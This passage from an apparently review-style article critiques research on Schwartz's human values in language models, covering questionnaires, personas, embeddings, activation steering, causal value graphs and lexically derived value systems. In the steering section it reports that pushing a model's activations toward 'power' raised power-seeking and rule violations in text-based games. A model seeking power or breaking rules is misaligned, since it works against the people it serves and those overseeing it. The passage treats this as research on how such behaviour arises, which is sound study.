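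Eight open models answered both versions of the portraits without a persona. On average, the value an item was meant to measure accounted for 53 percent of the variation in a model's ratings in the original version and 43 percent in the rewritten version. Random labels would give 23 percent. The drop appeared in only five of the eight models and could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Most of the agreement between items therefore remained.

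This is only mildly reassuring, because the models could still recognize most of the values in the rewritten items. Their recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The study also tested item agreement, not the circle of values, which Pellert and colleagues could partly recover from the wording of PVQ-RR items alone.

Song and colleagues also compared four models with their versions from before they were trained to follow instructions. For the original items, the intended value explained 42 percent of the variation before this training and 61 percent after it. For the rewritten items, it explained about 45 percent both times. Rozen and colleagues had asked whether models learn about values from their original training text or from later training. At least for item agreement, much was already present after the original training, and later training mainly strengthened it where the value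 was easy to spot.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues examined whether personas have an effect outside the questionnaire. They told seven models to answer as, for example, a man, a person over 80, or someone with right-wing views, and compared the changes in value scores with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the changes had exactly the same pattern as the human differences.

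On the 40-item questionnaire, the average similarity was 0.60. It was highest for ages 20 to 39 (0.95) and over 80 (0.89), and close to zero for women (0.06) and university graduates (0.10). The changes the personas produced were also more than three times as large as the differences between human groups, relative to the spread of values within a profile.

The researchers then looked at how likely the models were to give certain replies to everyday requests for advice and opinions. Ratings by 681 people linked each reply to particular values. The personas changed the models' probabilities, but not in the human pattern. The average similarity with human group differences here was −0.03.

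This is the best evidence so far that a persona can look human on a questionnaire without behaving that way elsewhere. An important limitation is that the probability of a whole prewritten reply depends on its length and style as well as its values, so a persona that changes how the model talks could change the result without changing the model's priorities. Song and colleagues also used demographic personas rather than value anchors. A model playing "a person over 80" has to guess that person's values, whereas an anchor states one of them directly and might carry over better beyond the questionnaire.

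No published study seems to have checked whether the circle still appears when personas answer items that don't make clear which value is being measured. No one seems to have repeated the anchoring experiment on a leading closed model newer than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, either. The newest models in the persona studies, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, are open models from 2025.

Newer models might respond less to anchors. Zhang and colleagues, whose 106 models include Claude Opus 4.6, report that prompts are enough to shift some values, while others hardly move without further training. The map could easily fail to show such a change, because the strength of the anchor's effect cancels out in the cosine derivation, even if it differs from one value to another. Power could still appear in the right place on the circle if a model barely changed its rating of it, as long as the small changes were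 larger than the random variation between runs.

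## Evidence from inside the models: embeddings, activations and steering

Questionnaires capture only a model's answers, so researchers have also looked for Schwartz's circle in the numbers a model computes before it answers. In a result that threatens the whole comparison with people, Pellert and colleagues recovered much of the map of human values from the wording of the 57 PVQ-RR items, without asking any person or model to answer them.

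### A circle without respondents

Pellert and colleagues' best embedding model turns each item into a list of 4,096 numbers. They averaged the lists for each value's items, then correlated the values as if each position in the list were a respondent.

The items' shared wording hides opposition in the raw lists, and subtracting the average list reveals it. For example, suppose each item has only three numbers, the first reflecting the shared wording and the other two the content.

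| Item about | Raw list | After subtracting the average list |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 5, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Helping others | 5, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Obedience | 5, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Personal success | 5, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −1 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two lists match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the raw lists, freedom has a similarity of 0.96 with helping others and 0.92 with obedience, so the two pairs are hard to tell apart. After the subtraction, the similarities are 0 and −1.

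The arithmetic is the same as in centering people's ratings, but it removes wording the items share instead of a person's rating habit, so a negative correlation means something different. In the centered ratings, it means that people who give one value extra weight tend to give the other less. In the embeddings, it means only that two items are less alike than items in this questionnaire usually are, which doesn't imply that anyone has trouble pursuing both goals.

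Even so, the match with people was good. Across all pairs of values, the embeddings had a correlation of 0.74 with human answers, so they explain 55 percent of the variance (0.74² ≈ 0.55). In the embeddings, items for the same value had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for people, and humility had the lowest alpha in both cases.

The maps matched less closely. Tucker's phi, the similarity measure from the study of 49 cultural groups, was 0.88 for one dimension and 0.82 for the other. By that study's standards, 0.82 is a mismatch, as were the scores of Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines on the second dimension. These figures come from the best of five embedding models. The other four had average alphas between 0.57 and 0.67, and the lowest came from a model that other researchers had trained specifically on personality questionnaires.

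The embedding models may have been trained on the questionnaire or papers about it. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models that the aim was to reconstruct a map of values. That argument is weak, because a model trained on many psychology papers could have learned to give items about tradition and conformity similar embeddings, whatever the prompt.

### Answers that follow from the wording

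The idea that wording can produce survey results is older than modern language models. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, called it the semantic theory of survey response. In their simplest example, someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly give "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same rating. Nobody can predict the first answer from the wording, but the second answer follows from the first because of what the words mean.

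To test the theory, they estimated how similar in meaning the items in several workplace surveys were. One of their algorithms learns which words appear in similar contexts in a large collection of texts. It can detect that "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" are close in meaning, although they share no words. The estimates explained between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in the correlations between people's answers to the items. They also predicted how ratings of leadership were related to its supposed results, such as motivation. A survey could therefore seem to show that good leaders motivate their staff when the two sets of questions merely overlap in meaning.

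The exception was a personality test. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because the designers of such tests sometimes avoid items that mean nearly the same thing. The PVQ-RR is somewhere in between. Its three items for each value are often close in meaning, but items for different values usually aren't. A person who thinks obeying laws is important can also want excitement without contradicting herself, so logic alone can't explain why tradition and stimulation are on opposite sides of the map.

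The embedding result could mean that the circle is partly a feature of language. People know which goals sound alike and which sound opposed, and they answer accordingly, perhaps without having such orderly priorities. The result could also mean that language reflects how people's motives are organized. If devout people tend to respect authority, then writing about devotion will often mention authority, and a model trained on that writing will give the two topics similar embeddings.

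Some of the human evidence favors the second interpretation, because wording alone can't explain it. In the European Social Survey, the opposition between growth and protection values was much stronger in more developed countries, although the questionnaire was the same apart from translation. The human priming experiments also found effects on people's behavior as well as their answers. But wording may still make the circle look neater than people's motives are.

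A fairer test of the embeddings would leave out the easiest pairs. Eight of the 171 pairs join narrower values that share a broad name, such as the two kinds of conformity, and a text model could match many of these by topic alone. Pellert and colleagues also suggest comparing embeddings with the maps of individual countries. If language reflects local motives, the embeddings of the Chinese items should match the Chinese map better than they match the pooled map. *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* (2018) gives some reason to expect this, because it suggests that algorithms predict answers better when they are sensitive to respondents' language habits.

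Wording is a bigger problem for studies of models than for studies of people. Researchers can check people's answers against their votes or their attendance at religious services, but a language model could produce the whole circle of values from relationships it learned from text. It might follow the meaning of the items more closely than people do. According to *Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), how closely people's answers follow the meaning of the items is related to their personality and cognitive ability.

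Studies of personas should therefore compare their maps with one drawn from the items alone, as well as with chance. The two phi values average 0.85, which implies a mismatch of about 0.28 on Rozen and colleagues' scale (1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28), if the maps have similar proportions. All six of their models did better than this with value anchors, at 0.10 to 0.23, but most of their results with other prompts were worse. Value anchoring therefore seems to draw on something beyond the wording of the items, while many of the other maps show nothing that isn't already in that wording.

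This objection applies less to the value ranking. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* (2020) explains that the semantic theory predicts how answers to different items are related, not how high they are. The wording of two items doesn't determine whether a respondent will rate caring above power.

### How to extract a value direction

Embeddings summarize a text, but researchers can also look inside a model while it writes. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers called its activation. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, each list has 3,584 numbers.

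To find the direction for tradition, researchers collect responses that express tradition and responses that don't. They average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activation with the value − average activation without it

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). In this tiny model, expressing tradition would go with a higher first number and have nothing to do with the second. Researchers can then add the direction to the activations while the model is writing:

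new activation = old activation + α · v

This is called steering, and α controls its strength. If the model then expresses tradition more, the direction affects what the model writes and isn't merely correlated with it.

### Spontaneous and prompted values

Han and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same direction when it expresses a value spontaneously and when a prompt tells it to. They took 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered them once without any instruction about values and once with a prompt to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 91.5 percent of the time.

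For every value, the spontaneous and prompted directions were similar to some degree, whereas two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. To see how much the overlap mattered, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with each direction, then again after removing its overlap with the other. The table shows the average rise in the target value's score across ten values and five languages.

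| Direction | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free-text answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Spontaneous, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The directions came only from English responses, yet they also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they capture more than English vocabulary. The questionnaire gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same kind of questionnaire to choose the steering layer and strength.

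Steering also changed behavior in a set of text-based games that record harmful choices. Steering toward power raised power-seeking by 7 to 11 percent and rule violations by 9 to 12 percent. Steering toward benevolence lowered power-seeking by about 3 percent and rule violations by 8 to 10 percent. These results are better evidence than the questionnaire that the directions affect behavior, although they cover only two values in one model.

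Han and colleagues then split each value's two directions into a shared part and a differing part. If the directions are equally long, the shared part points along their average and the differing part along their difference. In a principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions that capture the most variation, the top two captured 72.5 percent of the variation among the ten shared parts. Ten unrelated directions would give about 22 percent. Plotted on these two dimensions, the shared parts were grouped roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The differing parts did not form a circle, and two dimensions captured less of their variation.

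This suggests that the model uses the same value concepts whether or not a prompt mentions values. The differences seem to be more about style. Prompted directions favor obvious value words, such as "success" for achievement, while spontaneous ones favor more general words, such as "project".

The 72.5 percent shows only that the directions nearly fit on a flat map. The evidence that they are in the right order is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B did better than both chance baselines with ten values, but in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one minus the disparity was 0.24 for both the actual and the random directions.

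The researchers also looked for individual neurons that contribute to the shared parts. When they amplified these neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, the questionnaire score for the target value rose by 1.44 points on average. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of some neurons fit the value. For example, it described one neuron for tradition as responding to religious and philosophical ideas. But the published examples include the same three neurons for both conformity and power, and one of these responds to phrases about how often something happens. Unless this is a mistake in the table, these neurons can't represent what is distinctive about either value.

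The way responses were sorted raises a more basic problem. One response that counted as expressing achievement gave advice on how to increase one's salary. Any good answer on that topic has to discuss skills, promotions and negotiation, whatever the model's own priorities are. The resulting direction may therefore reflect whether a text is about success rather than whether the model cares about success.

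### Steering twenty values

Abootorabi and colleagues examined a larger set of values and compared seven ways of steering. Their benchmark has 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that supports a particular value and a neutral answer. About 97 percent of the examples come from a collection of arguments about public issues that crowdworkers labeled with values. A language model wrote the neutral answers for these examples, and 89 of 100 generated answers checked manually were valid.

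Four of the seven methods compute a direction from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answers. The other three use a training objective, such as making the answer that supports the value more likely. The table shows how closely each method's directions in Qwen3.5-9B match the theoretical circle, before and after instruction tuning. A score of 1 would mean that the similarities between values rank exactly as the theory predicts. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the untuned model chose the answer for the target value.

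| Method | Based on | Before instruction training | After | Steering gain before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | Training objective | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | Training objective | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | Training objective | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

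OPT steered about as well as SAS but had almost none of the circular structure, because many different directions can make a model choose a particular answer. Optimization stops at any direction that works, even if it has little to do with how the model normally represents the value. So a researcher who can steer a model toward tradition has not necessarily found its concept of tradition.

The two groups did not steer equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the comparison. SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer produced gains of 18 to 20 points, while the three methods based on a training objective produced gains of 6 to 8. Steering strength and circular structure are therefore harder to separate than the Qwen results suggest.

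The labels may also produce part of the circle, because one argument can carry several. A text about respecting one's elders might serve as an example of both tradition and conformity, which would make the two directions more similar. When Abootorabi and colleagues used arguments with a single label wherever possible, the score for SAS in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and that for CAA from 0.46 to 0.32. Only about half the examples in this test had a single label, so a stricter test might lower the scores further. Rewording all the examples or choosing new ones made much less difference.

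Larger models generally scored higher with CAA. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.46 for the largest tested, with 9 billion parameters. But Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored only 0.38. Small differences between model families mean little, because the published results give both 0.37 and 0.50 for what appears to be the same test of Llama 3.1 8B.

The drop after instruction training is harder to explain. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that this training disturbs the structure a model learned from its original text, but Song and colleagues found that it made answers to items for the same value more consistent. Both could be true, since a model can learn to answer more consistently while its internal arrangement of values becomes less circular. But the evidence for the drop comes from two versions of a single model, so the drop may not occur in others.

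### What happened to opposing values

Value anchoring changes a persona's other values in a wave pattern around the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering does the same. They steered the model toward each of the 20 values in turn and measured how often it chose answers that supported each of the other 19.

Some steering directions make a model choose value-laden answers of all kinds, and some values are easy to raise whatever the direction. The researchers corrected for both by subtracting each direction's average effect and each value's average change. With the methods based on activations, the corrected effects tended to be positive for nearby values and to fall with distance around the circle. On a scale where 1 means the effects fell at every step, these methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. The methods based on a training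 objective scored between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, where steering tended to raise distant values more than neighboring ones.

The corrected numbers can't show that the better methods suppress opposing values, as Abootorabi and colleagues say they do. Suppose steering toward tradition makes the model choose conformity answers 12 points more often and stimulation answers 4 points more often. If the average effect is 8 points, subtracting it gives corrected effects of +4 and −4, even though the model now chooses both kinds of answers more often. The results do support the claim that steering helps opposing values less than neighboring ones, as the theory predicts. To show suppression, the researchers would have to report the uncorrected changes.

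The individual effects are also noisy. The researchers appear to have kept only about 20 test questions per value, so one changed answer moves a result by about 5 points. Averaging over many pairs of values reduces this noise, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the effect of any one value on another.

They also argue that directions with a better circular structure have more predictable effects on other values. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle correlated at 0.84 with how well the effects followed the theory. But the steering gain for the target value correlated almost as strongly with how well the effects followed the theory, at 0.78. With so few cases, the difference between the two correlations is too small to show that the circular structure itself makes the effects more predictable.

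### Causal graphs of values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, used arrows instead of a circle to show how values are related. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. They studied 17 values, including religiousness, resilience and social cynicism, from a collection of psychological tests in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

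To make the values vary, the researchers gave the models 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, as well as an empty role. They combined each role with 25 internal changes, made using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Each change amplified one of the 25 features that were most active on the words "your values" by a factor of 100. An algorithm then built a graph for each model from the 2,525 sets of scores. It removes the link between two values if they are unrelated after accounting for other values, then uses the remaining links to work out which way the arrows between values point.

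For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory. Kang and colleagues then tested both graphs on new roles and questions. The table shows how often values changed when each graph predicted a change and when it didn't.

| Test | Model's graph: change predicted | No change predicted | Reference graph: change predicted | No change predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
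| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

Each model's own graph was somewhat useful for predicting which values would change, especially for feature steering in Llama. The reference graph was misleading, because in all four tests the values it predicted would stay the same changed more often than the ones it predicted would change. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures still differ from human ones.

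The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because no human data went into the reference graph. Schwartz's theory specifies which values are compatible but not which ones cause changes in others, and it doesn't cover most of the 17 values in this form. GPT-4o had to invent much of the graph, so the graph's failure may show only that GPT-4o guessed badly. A graph built in the same way from the answers of several thousand people would be a proper benchmark.

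The arrows may not show causes either. The role of a nurse could raise both concern for others and caution without either value affecting the other, and the algorithm could wrongly link the two. The test also counts any change as a success, so a prediction that religiousness affects resilience would pass whether resilience rose or fell. The results therefore can't show whether opposing values move in opposite directions, which is the main prediction of Schwartz's circle.

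### Held values or knowledge of value words?

The internal evidence shows that at least some models represent related values in similar ways, and that these representations can affect what the models write. It's much weaker evidence that a model holds any of those values. One reason is that the circle was clearer before instruction training, when Qwen3.5 was mainly a predictor of text. A model at that stage can continue a sermon as readily as a travel blog, and it has no obvious priorities. A circle in its activations most likely reflects what it has learned about how people write and argue.

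The map of directions also doesn't show which values a model favors. A model needs a concept of power to write a convincing tyrant, recognize one in a news story or refuse to help one. Two models could have identical maps even if one consistently chose power over benevolence and the other did the opposite.

A model can both know about a value and prioritize it, and it has to represent tradition in order to give it weight. The steering experiments show that such representations can change a model's choices when researchers strengthen them. Whether the model holds those values depends on whether they guide its choices without intervention. To test this, researchers could give a model hundreds of varied dilemmas between tradition and stimulation and record its activations just before it answers. If the relative strength of the activation directions for tradition and stimulation predicted its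 choices in new situations, and removing one direction changed those choices in the expected way, the model would be using these concepts to decide as well as to describe.

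## Value systems built from the models' own words

A questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, such as the PVQ-RR, can only measure the values in that theory. It has no items for being accurate or staying neutral, even if a model's answers depend mainly on them. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (2024) calls this use of a ready-made list "top-down" and recommends it when researchers already know which values are relevant. The bottom-up alternative is to see which values appear in text that models have written.

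*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) argues that models' values may differ from human ones because theories of human values assume personal motives and a social life, which models lack. This is reasonable, since Schwartz derived his values from such needs. But models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up the human pattern of values without the needs behind it.

### The lexical approach

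The bottom-up method comes from personality psychology. It is based on the assumption that people are more likely to have words for the characteristics that matter most to them, an idea that *From Affect to Values* credits to the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Researchers collect trait words from dictionaries, remove synonyms and obscure terms, and ask people to rate themselves or others on the rest. They then look for factors, groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic, both words may belong to one factor, extraversion. The best-known result is the Big Five model of personality.

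The psychologist Boele De Raad and his colleagues used this approach to compare value words in the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. Schwartz responded in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017). He found it surprising that none of their factors was about security, which people care about a great deal when they feel threatened. He also argued that his theory is not a list of words, and that any culture's value words should have a place on the circle that fits their motives. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues defended their method in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017), mainly by arguing that it covers the whole range of values well.

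The two approaches can lead to the same structure. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik found Schwartz's circle in answers to an Estonian questionnaire that came from a lexical study, and a study that starts from language models' words could find it too.

### Competence, character and integrity

Biedma and colleagues made the first attempt to build a value system for models in this way. They asked more than 30 models to name their values and varied settings such as the sampling temperature, which gave them 525 "respondents". The answers contained 197 different value words. The researchers grouped words that often occurred together or had similar meanings, and GPT-4 named the groups:

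- *Competence*, with words such as "accuracy", "knowledge" and "helpful"
- *Character*, with words such as "empathy", "kindness" and "altruism"
- *Integrity*, with words such as "fairness", "confidentiality" and "accountability"

Models that had not been trained as assistants gave very different answers. One version of LLaMA listed family, happiness, work, money, health and faith, while the assistant Tulu 2 listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. The words from the non-assistant models formed four groups that resembled Schwartz's higher-order values. Biedma and colleagues conclude that these models absorb human values from their training text and that later training replaces them with more specialized ones. A simpler explanation is that a model without assistant training continues the prompt as a person would, while an assistant describes its job.

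They also claim that models' values "do not inherently conflict", whereas achievement and benevolence do in people. The method can't support this claim, because a model that only lists its values never has to give one up for another. A person who listed "success" and "kindness" would seem free of conflict too.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues criticize the use of co-occurrence more directly in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025). They matched each of Biedma and colleagues' words to the closest Schwartz value and calculated how often the values appeared together. Hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbors on Schwartz's circle, had the lowest score of all 45 pairs, while benevolence and achievement had one of the higher scores.

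Two problems weaken this check. The word list contained no good match for hedonism, achievement or self-direction by Ye and colleagues' own criterion, so the scores for these values are based on loosely related words. The check also rests on the assumption that a departure from Schwartz's theory is a sign of a bad method, although both studies were meant to test whether models depart from it.

### From advice to five factors

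Ye and colleagues avoid asking models what they value. Their method, the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, has five steps:

1. A language model goes through four collections of model-written text and extracts short statements that express a value, such as a preference for a creative job over a highly structured one.
2. Another model names the values behind each statement. This produced 1,183 different value terms.
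3. A program removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent term of each pair, which left 123 terms.
4. The researchers ask 33 models for advice with 123 questions, one written for each term. Each model answers under 21 different prompts, which makes 693 "subjects". A scoring model then rates each subject on every term, using all of its answers.
5. Principal component analysis groups the terms whose scores vary together across the 693 subjects.

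The analysis suggested five or six factors, and the researchers kept five. They dropped terms that didn't fit clearly, which left 92.

| Factor | Terms | Examples | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | 15 | Realism, order, prudence | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | 6 | Confidence, impact, achievement | 0.76 |
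| Rationality | 4 | Objectivity, logic, neutrality | 0.72 |

Social responsibility has the highest alpha, but alpha rises with the number of terms, and this factor is large. The average correlation between two terms, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.34 for social responsibility and 0.39 for rationality, so rationality is more coherent by this measure. Social responsibility also combines quite different terms, including accuracy, work-life balance and cultural preservation. The factor names can mislead. "Rule-following" is one of the weaker terms in the factor named after it, and conformity loads negatively on the risk-taking factor.

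The scoring model may have created some of these groups. If an answer recommends treating everyone fairly, the scorer will probably score it high on equity, equality and justice together, because the words mean similar things. The wording of questionnaire items causes the same problem. Ye and colleagues could check for it by scoring advice from several hundred people in the same way. If the same five factors appeared, they would not be specific to models.

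### Where the factors fall on the circle

Ye and colleagues also scored the 693 subjects on Schwartz's ten values. The table gives the correlations for three of the factors, with the values in circular order.

| Schwartz value | Risk-taking | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
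| Achievement | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | −0.78 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| Conformity | −0.72 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | −0.57 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Risk-taking's correlations with the ten values follow the theory closely. They fall at every step from self-direction to security, then rise at every step around the rest of the circle. Fewer than one in 700 random orders of the values would fit this well, even if conformity and tradition can swap places. Subjects that encourage adventure also tend to play down security, as people who value stimulation do.

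Part of this result follows from how the scores are constructed. Safety, stability, conformity and tradition all count negatively toward risk-taking, and stimulation counts positively, so the two sets of scores overlap in content. Both sets also come from language-model ratings of the same subjects.

Rationality's highest correlation, 0.47 with universalism, is lower than the best match of any other factor, and its correlations rise and fall irregularly around the circle. Ye and colleagues see this as a difference between models and people, and suggest that models are often more rational. The irregular pattern suggests that Schwartz's values miss something in these answers. But objectivity and neutrality may be rules for how an assistant should give advice, and a human adviser at a bank or a clinic might score high on them too. Self-competence also departs from the theory, because it correlates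 with achievement but hardly at all with power, which sits next to achievement on the circle.

Ye and colleagues report that their five factors form a circle of their own, but they give no measure of how well the circle fits. The correlations between the factors fit a straight line almost perfectly, in the order rule-following, rationality, social responsibility, self-competence and risk-taking. On a full circle, the two ends of this line would be next to each other, but rule-following and risk-taking are the most opposed factors, with a correlation of −0.55.

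### Tests against Schwartz's values

To compare the two systems, Ye and colleagues first tested how well each explains the correlations between the terms. Researchers usually want a comparative fit index of at least 0.90 and an error index (RMSEA) of at most about 0.08.

| Value system | Comparative fit index | Error index | Accuracy of safety prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five new factors | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% |
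| Schwartz's four higher-order values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% |

None of the systems fits well, and the new one has the worst error index. It also had an advantage, because the researchers derived its factors from how these terms correlate. For Schwartz's values, a program assigned every term to the value closest in meaning, even "punctuality" and "user-centered". The researchers tested the new factors on data they had held back, but unless they split the data by model, both halves contained the same models and prompts.

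The safety test used a benchmark of harmful requests and a simple program trained to judge from two models' value scores which model was safer. The new factors did best, but the accuracies varied by 9 to 16 points, more than most of the differences between the value systems. The prediction is also less impressive than it sounds, because the value scores came from the models' answers to the same benchmark requests. A model that explains how to commit a crime will score low on both law-abiding behavior and safety because of the same answer.

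Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality counted toward safety, while risk-taking and self-competence counted against it. Yet the training target that the researchers derived from human preferences between answers set self-competence as high as possible, probably because people preferred useful answers as well as safe ones. A model trained toward this target was slightly more harmless than one trained with Schwartz's ten values (−1.26 compared with −1.40) and about equally helpful, but the researchers give no margins of error.

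They also report that models with more consistent values are safer, with a correlation of 0.73 across 17 models. The correlation depends on three models that are both the least consistent and the least safe. Without them, it is about zero.

### How many respondents are there?

The 693 subjects are far from independent. Seven of the 33 models are versions of Qwen1.5, five are OpenAI models and five are Llama models. Another six, from the Tulu and Vicuna families, are built on Llama 2. A common rule of thumb for clustered data is:

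effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of subjects, m is the number per model, and ρ is the correlation between subjects from the same model. If ρ is 0.5, the 693 subjects are equivalent to about 63 independent ones (693 / 11). The correlation of 0.28 between risk-taking and self-competence would then have a margin of error of about 0.23 instead of 0.07. The correlation of −0.78 with security would still be clearly different from zero, but several of the smaller ones might not be. The true number of independent subjects is probably even lower, since all the models share the same 21 prompts.

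The prompts raise a more serious problem. Ye and colleagues used one ordinary prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and 20 value anchors from Rozen and colleagues' study. Nineteen of the anchors name a value from Schwartz's theory, so about 90 percent of the subjects were models prompted to play an assistant with one of his values. Anchors spread around Schwartz's circle of values tend to produce a circle in the results, which could explain much of the orderly pattern for risk-taking.

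Ye and colleagues reply that favoring one value doesn't affect how other values correlate. This is wrong, because correlations depend on which personas are in the sample. If half the prompts move two values up or down together by a point and the other half move them a point in opposite directions, the correlation is 0. If the prompts that move them together are three times as common as the others, the correlation is 0.5, even though every persona behaves as before. Biedma and colleagues had the opposite problem because they varied the temperature, which barely changes what a model favors.

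Pooling different models can also hide the structure within each one, just as a correlation across countries can differ from the correlation within each country. Social responsibility and rationality correlate at 0.40, but this could be only because some developers train their models harder on both. Ye and colleagues could test this by subtracting each model's average scores before calculating the correlations. Until someone does, the five factors are best seen as a description of how this collection of models and prompts varies, not as the value system of any one model.

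### The case for keeping the human theory

Schwartz's theory has the practical advantage of staying the same when the models change. Biedma and colleagues found three factors in assistants and four in untrained models, and Ye and colleagues found five with other prompts and models. A developer who wants to know whether a new model scores higher on security than the last one needs a scale that doesn't depend on which models were sampled.

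Schwartz's theory also allows comparisons with people. Zhang and colleagues could place survey respondents and models in the same space because they scored both on Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues scored no people on their five factors, so nobody knows whether a model's rationality score is high by human standards. Schwartz's values have known links to helping, voting and other behavior, and Yehudai and colleagues found that personas reproduce many of these links in their answers. So far, the main evidence linking Ye's five factors to behavior is the safety test.

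Schwartz's list may not miss much, either. Ye and colleagues examined 512 real conversations of kinds likely to involve values and found at least one of his ten values in 93 percent of them. They present this as a weakness because every conversation contained at least six of their own 123 terms. But their method found an average of 48 terms per conversation, which suggests that it detects values very readily. A conversation can also involve one of Schwartz's values and still be mainly about accuracy or neutrality, so the 93 percent doesn't show whether his list is sufficient.

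Researchers could combine the two systems by keeping Schwartz's values as the common scale and adding a few terms, such as objectivity and neutrality, scored the same way for models and people. If rationality had a consistent place on Schwartz's circle in people but not in models, that would be much better evidence that models organize their values differently.

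## Values in scenarios and real conversations

People ask chatbots whether to take a job in another city or how to settle a quarrel, and the advice they get favors some values over others. They rarely ask questionnaire questions, such as how closely the chatbot resembles someone who cares about nature, and its answers to such questions may not predict its advice. Researchers have therefore begun to measure values in what models write and choose.

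Questionnaire answers can also be less steady than choices in scenarios. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four small models the 40-item portrait questionnaire ten times, along with 1,613 scenarios in which two values conflict. GLM4-9B changed its answer to every portrait at least once but never changed its choice of action in a scenario. Llama 3 8B changed its answer to 78 percent of the portraits and 29 percent of the scenarios. Part of this gap arises because a portrait has six possible answers and a scenario has two. Mistral-7B gave the same portrait answers in all ten runs but kept only about a fifth of them after minor changes to the prompts.

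### Turning text into scores

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, developed a method for scoring free text, called Generative Psychometrics for Values. It predates the five model-derived factors, which came from some of the same researchers. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits a text into short statements that each express a value and make sense alone, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights.
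2. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained for this purpose, judges whether a statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value.
3. A program averages the scores for each value over all the relevant statements.

The score for one statement is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose". If ValueLlama gives the statement about equal rights a 90 percent chance of supporting universalism and a 2 percent chance of opposing it, the score is 0.88. The method leaves out irrelevant and neutral statements, so a model that mentions tradition only once in a thousand answers, with approval, can get a high score for it.

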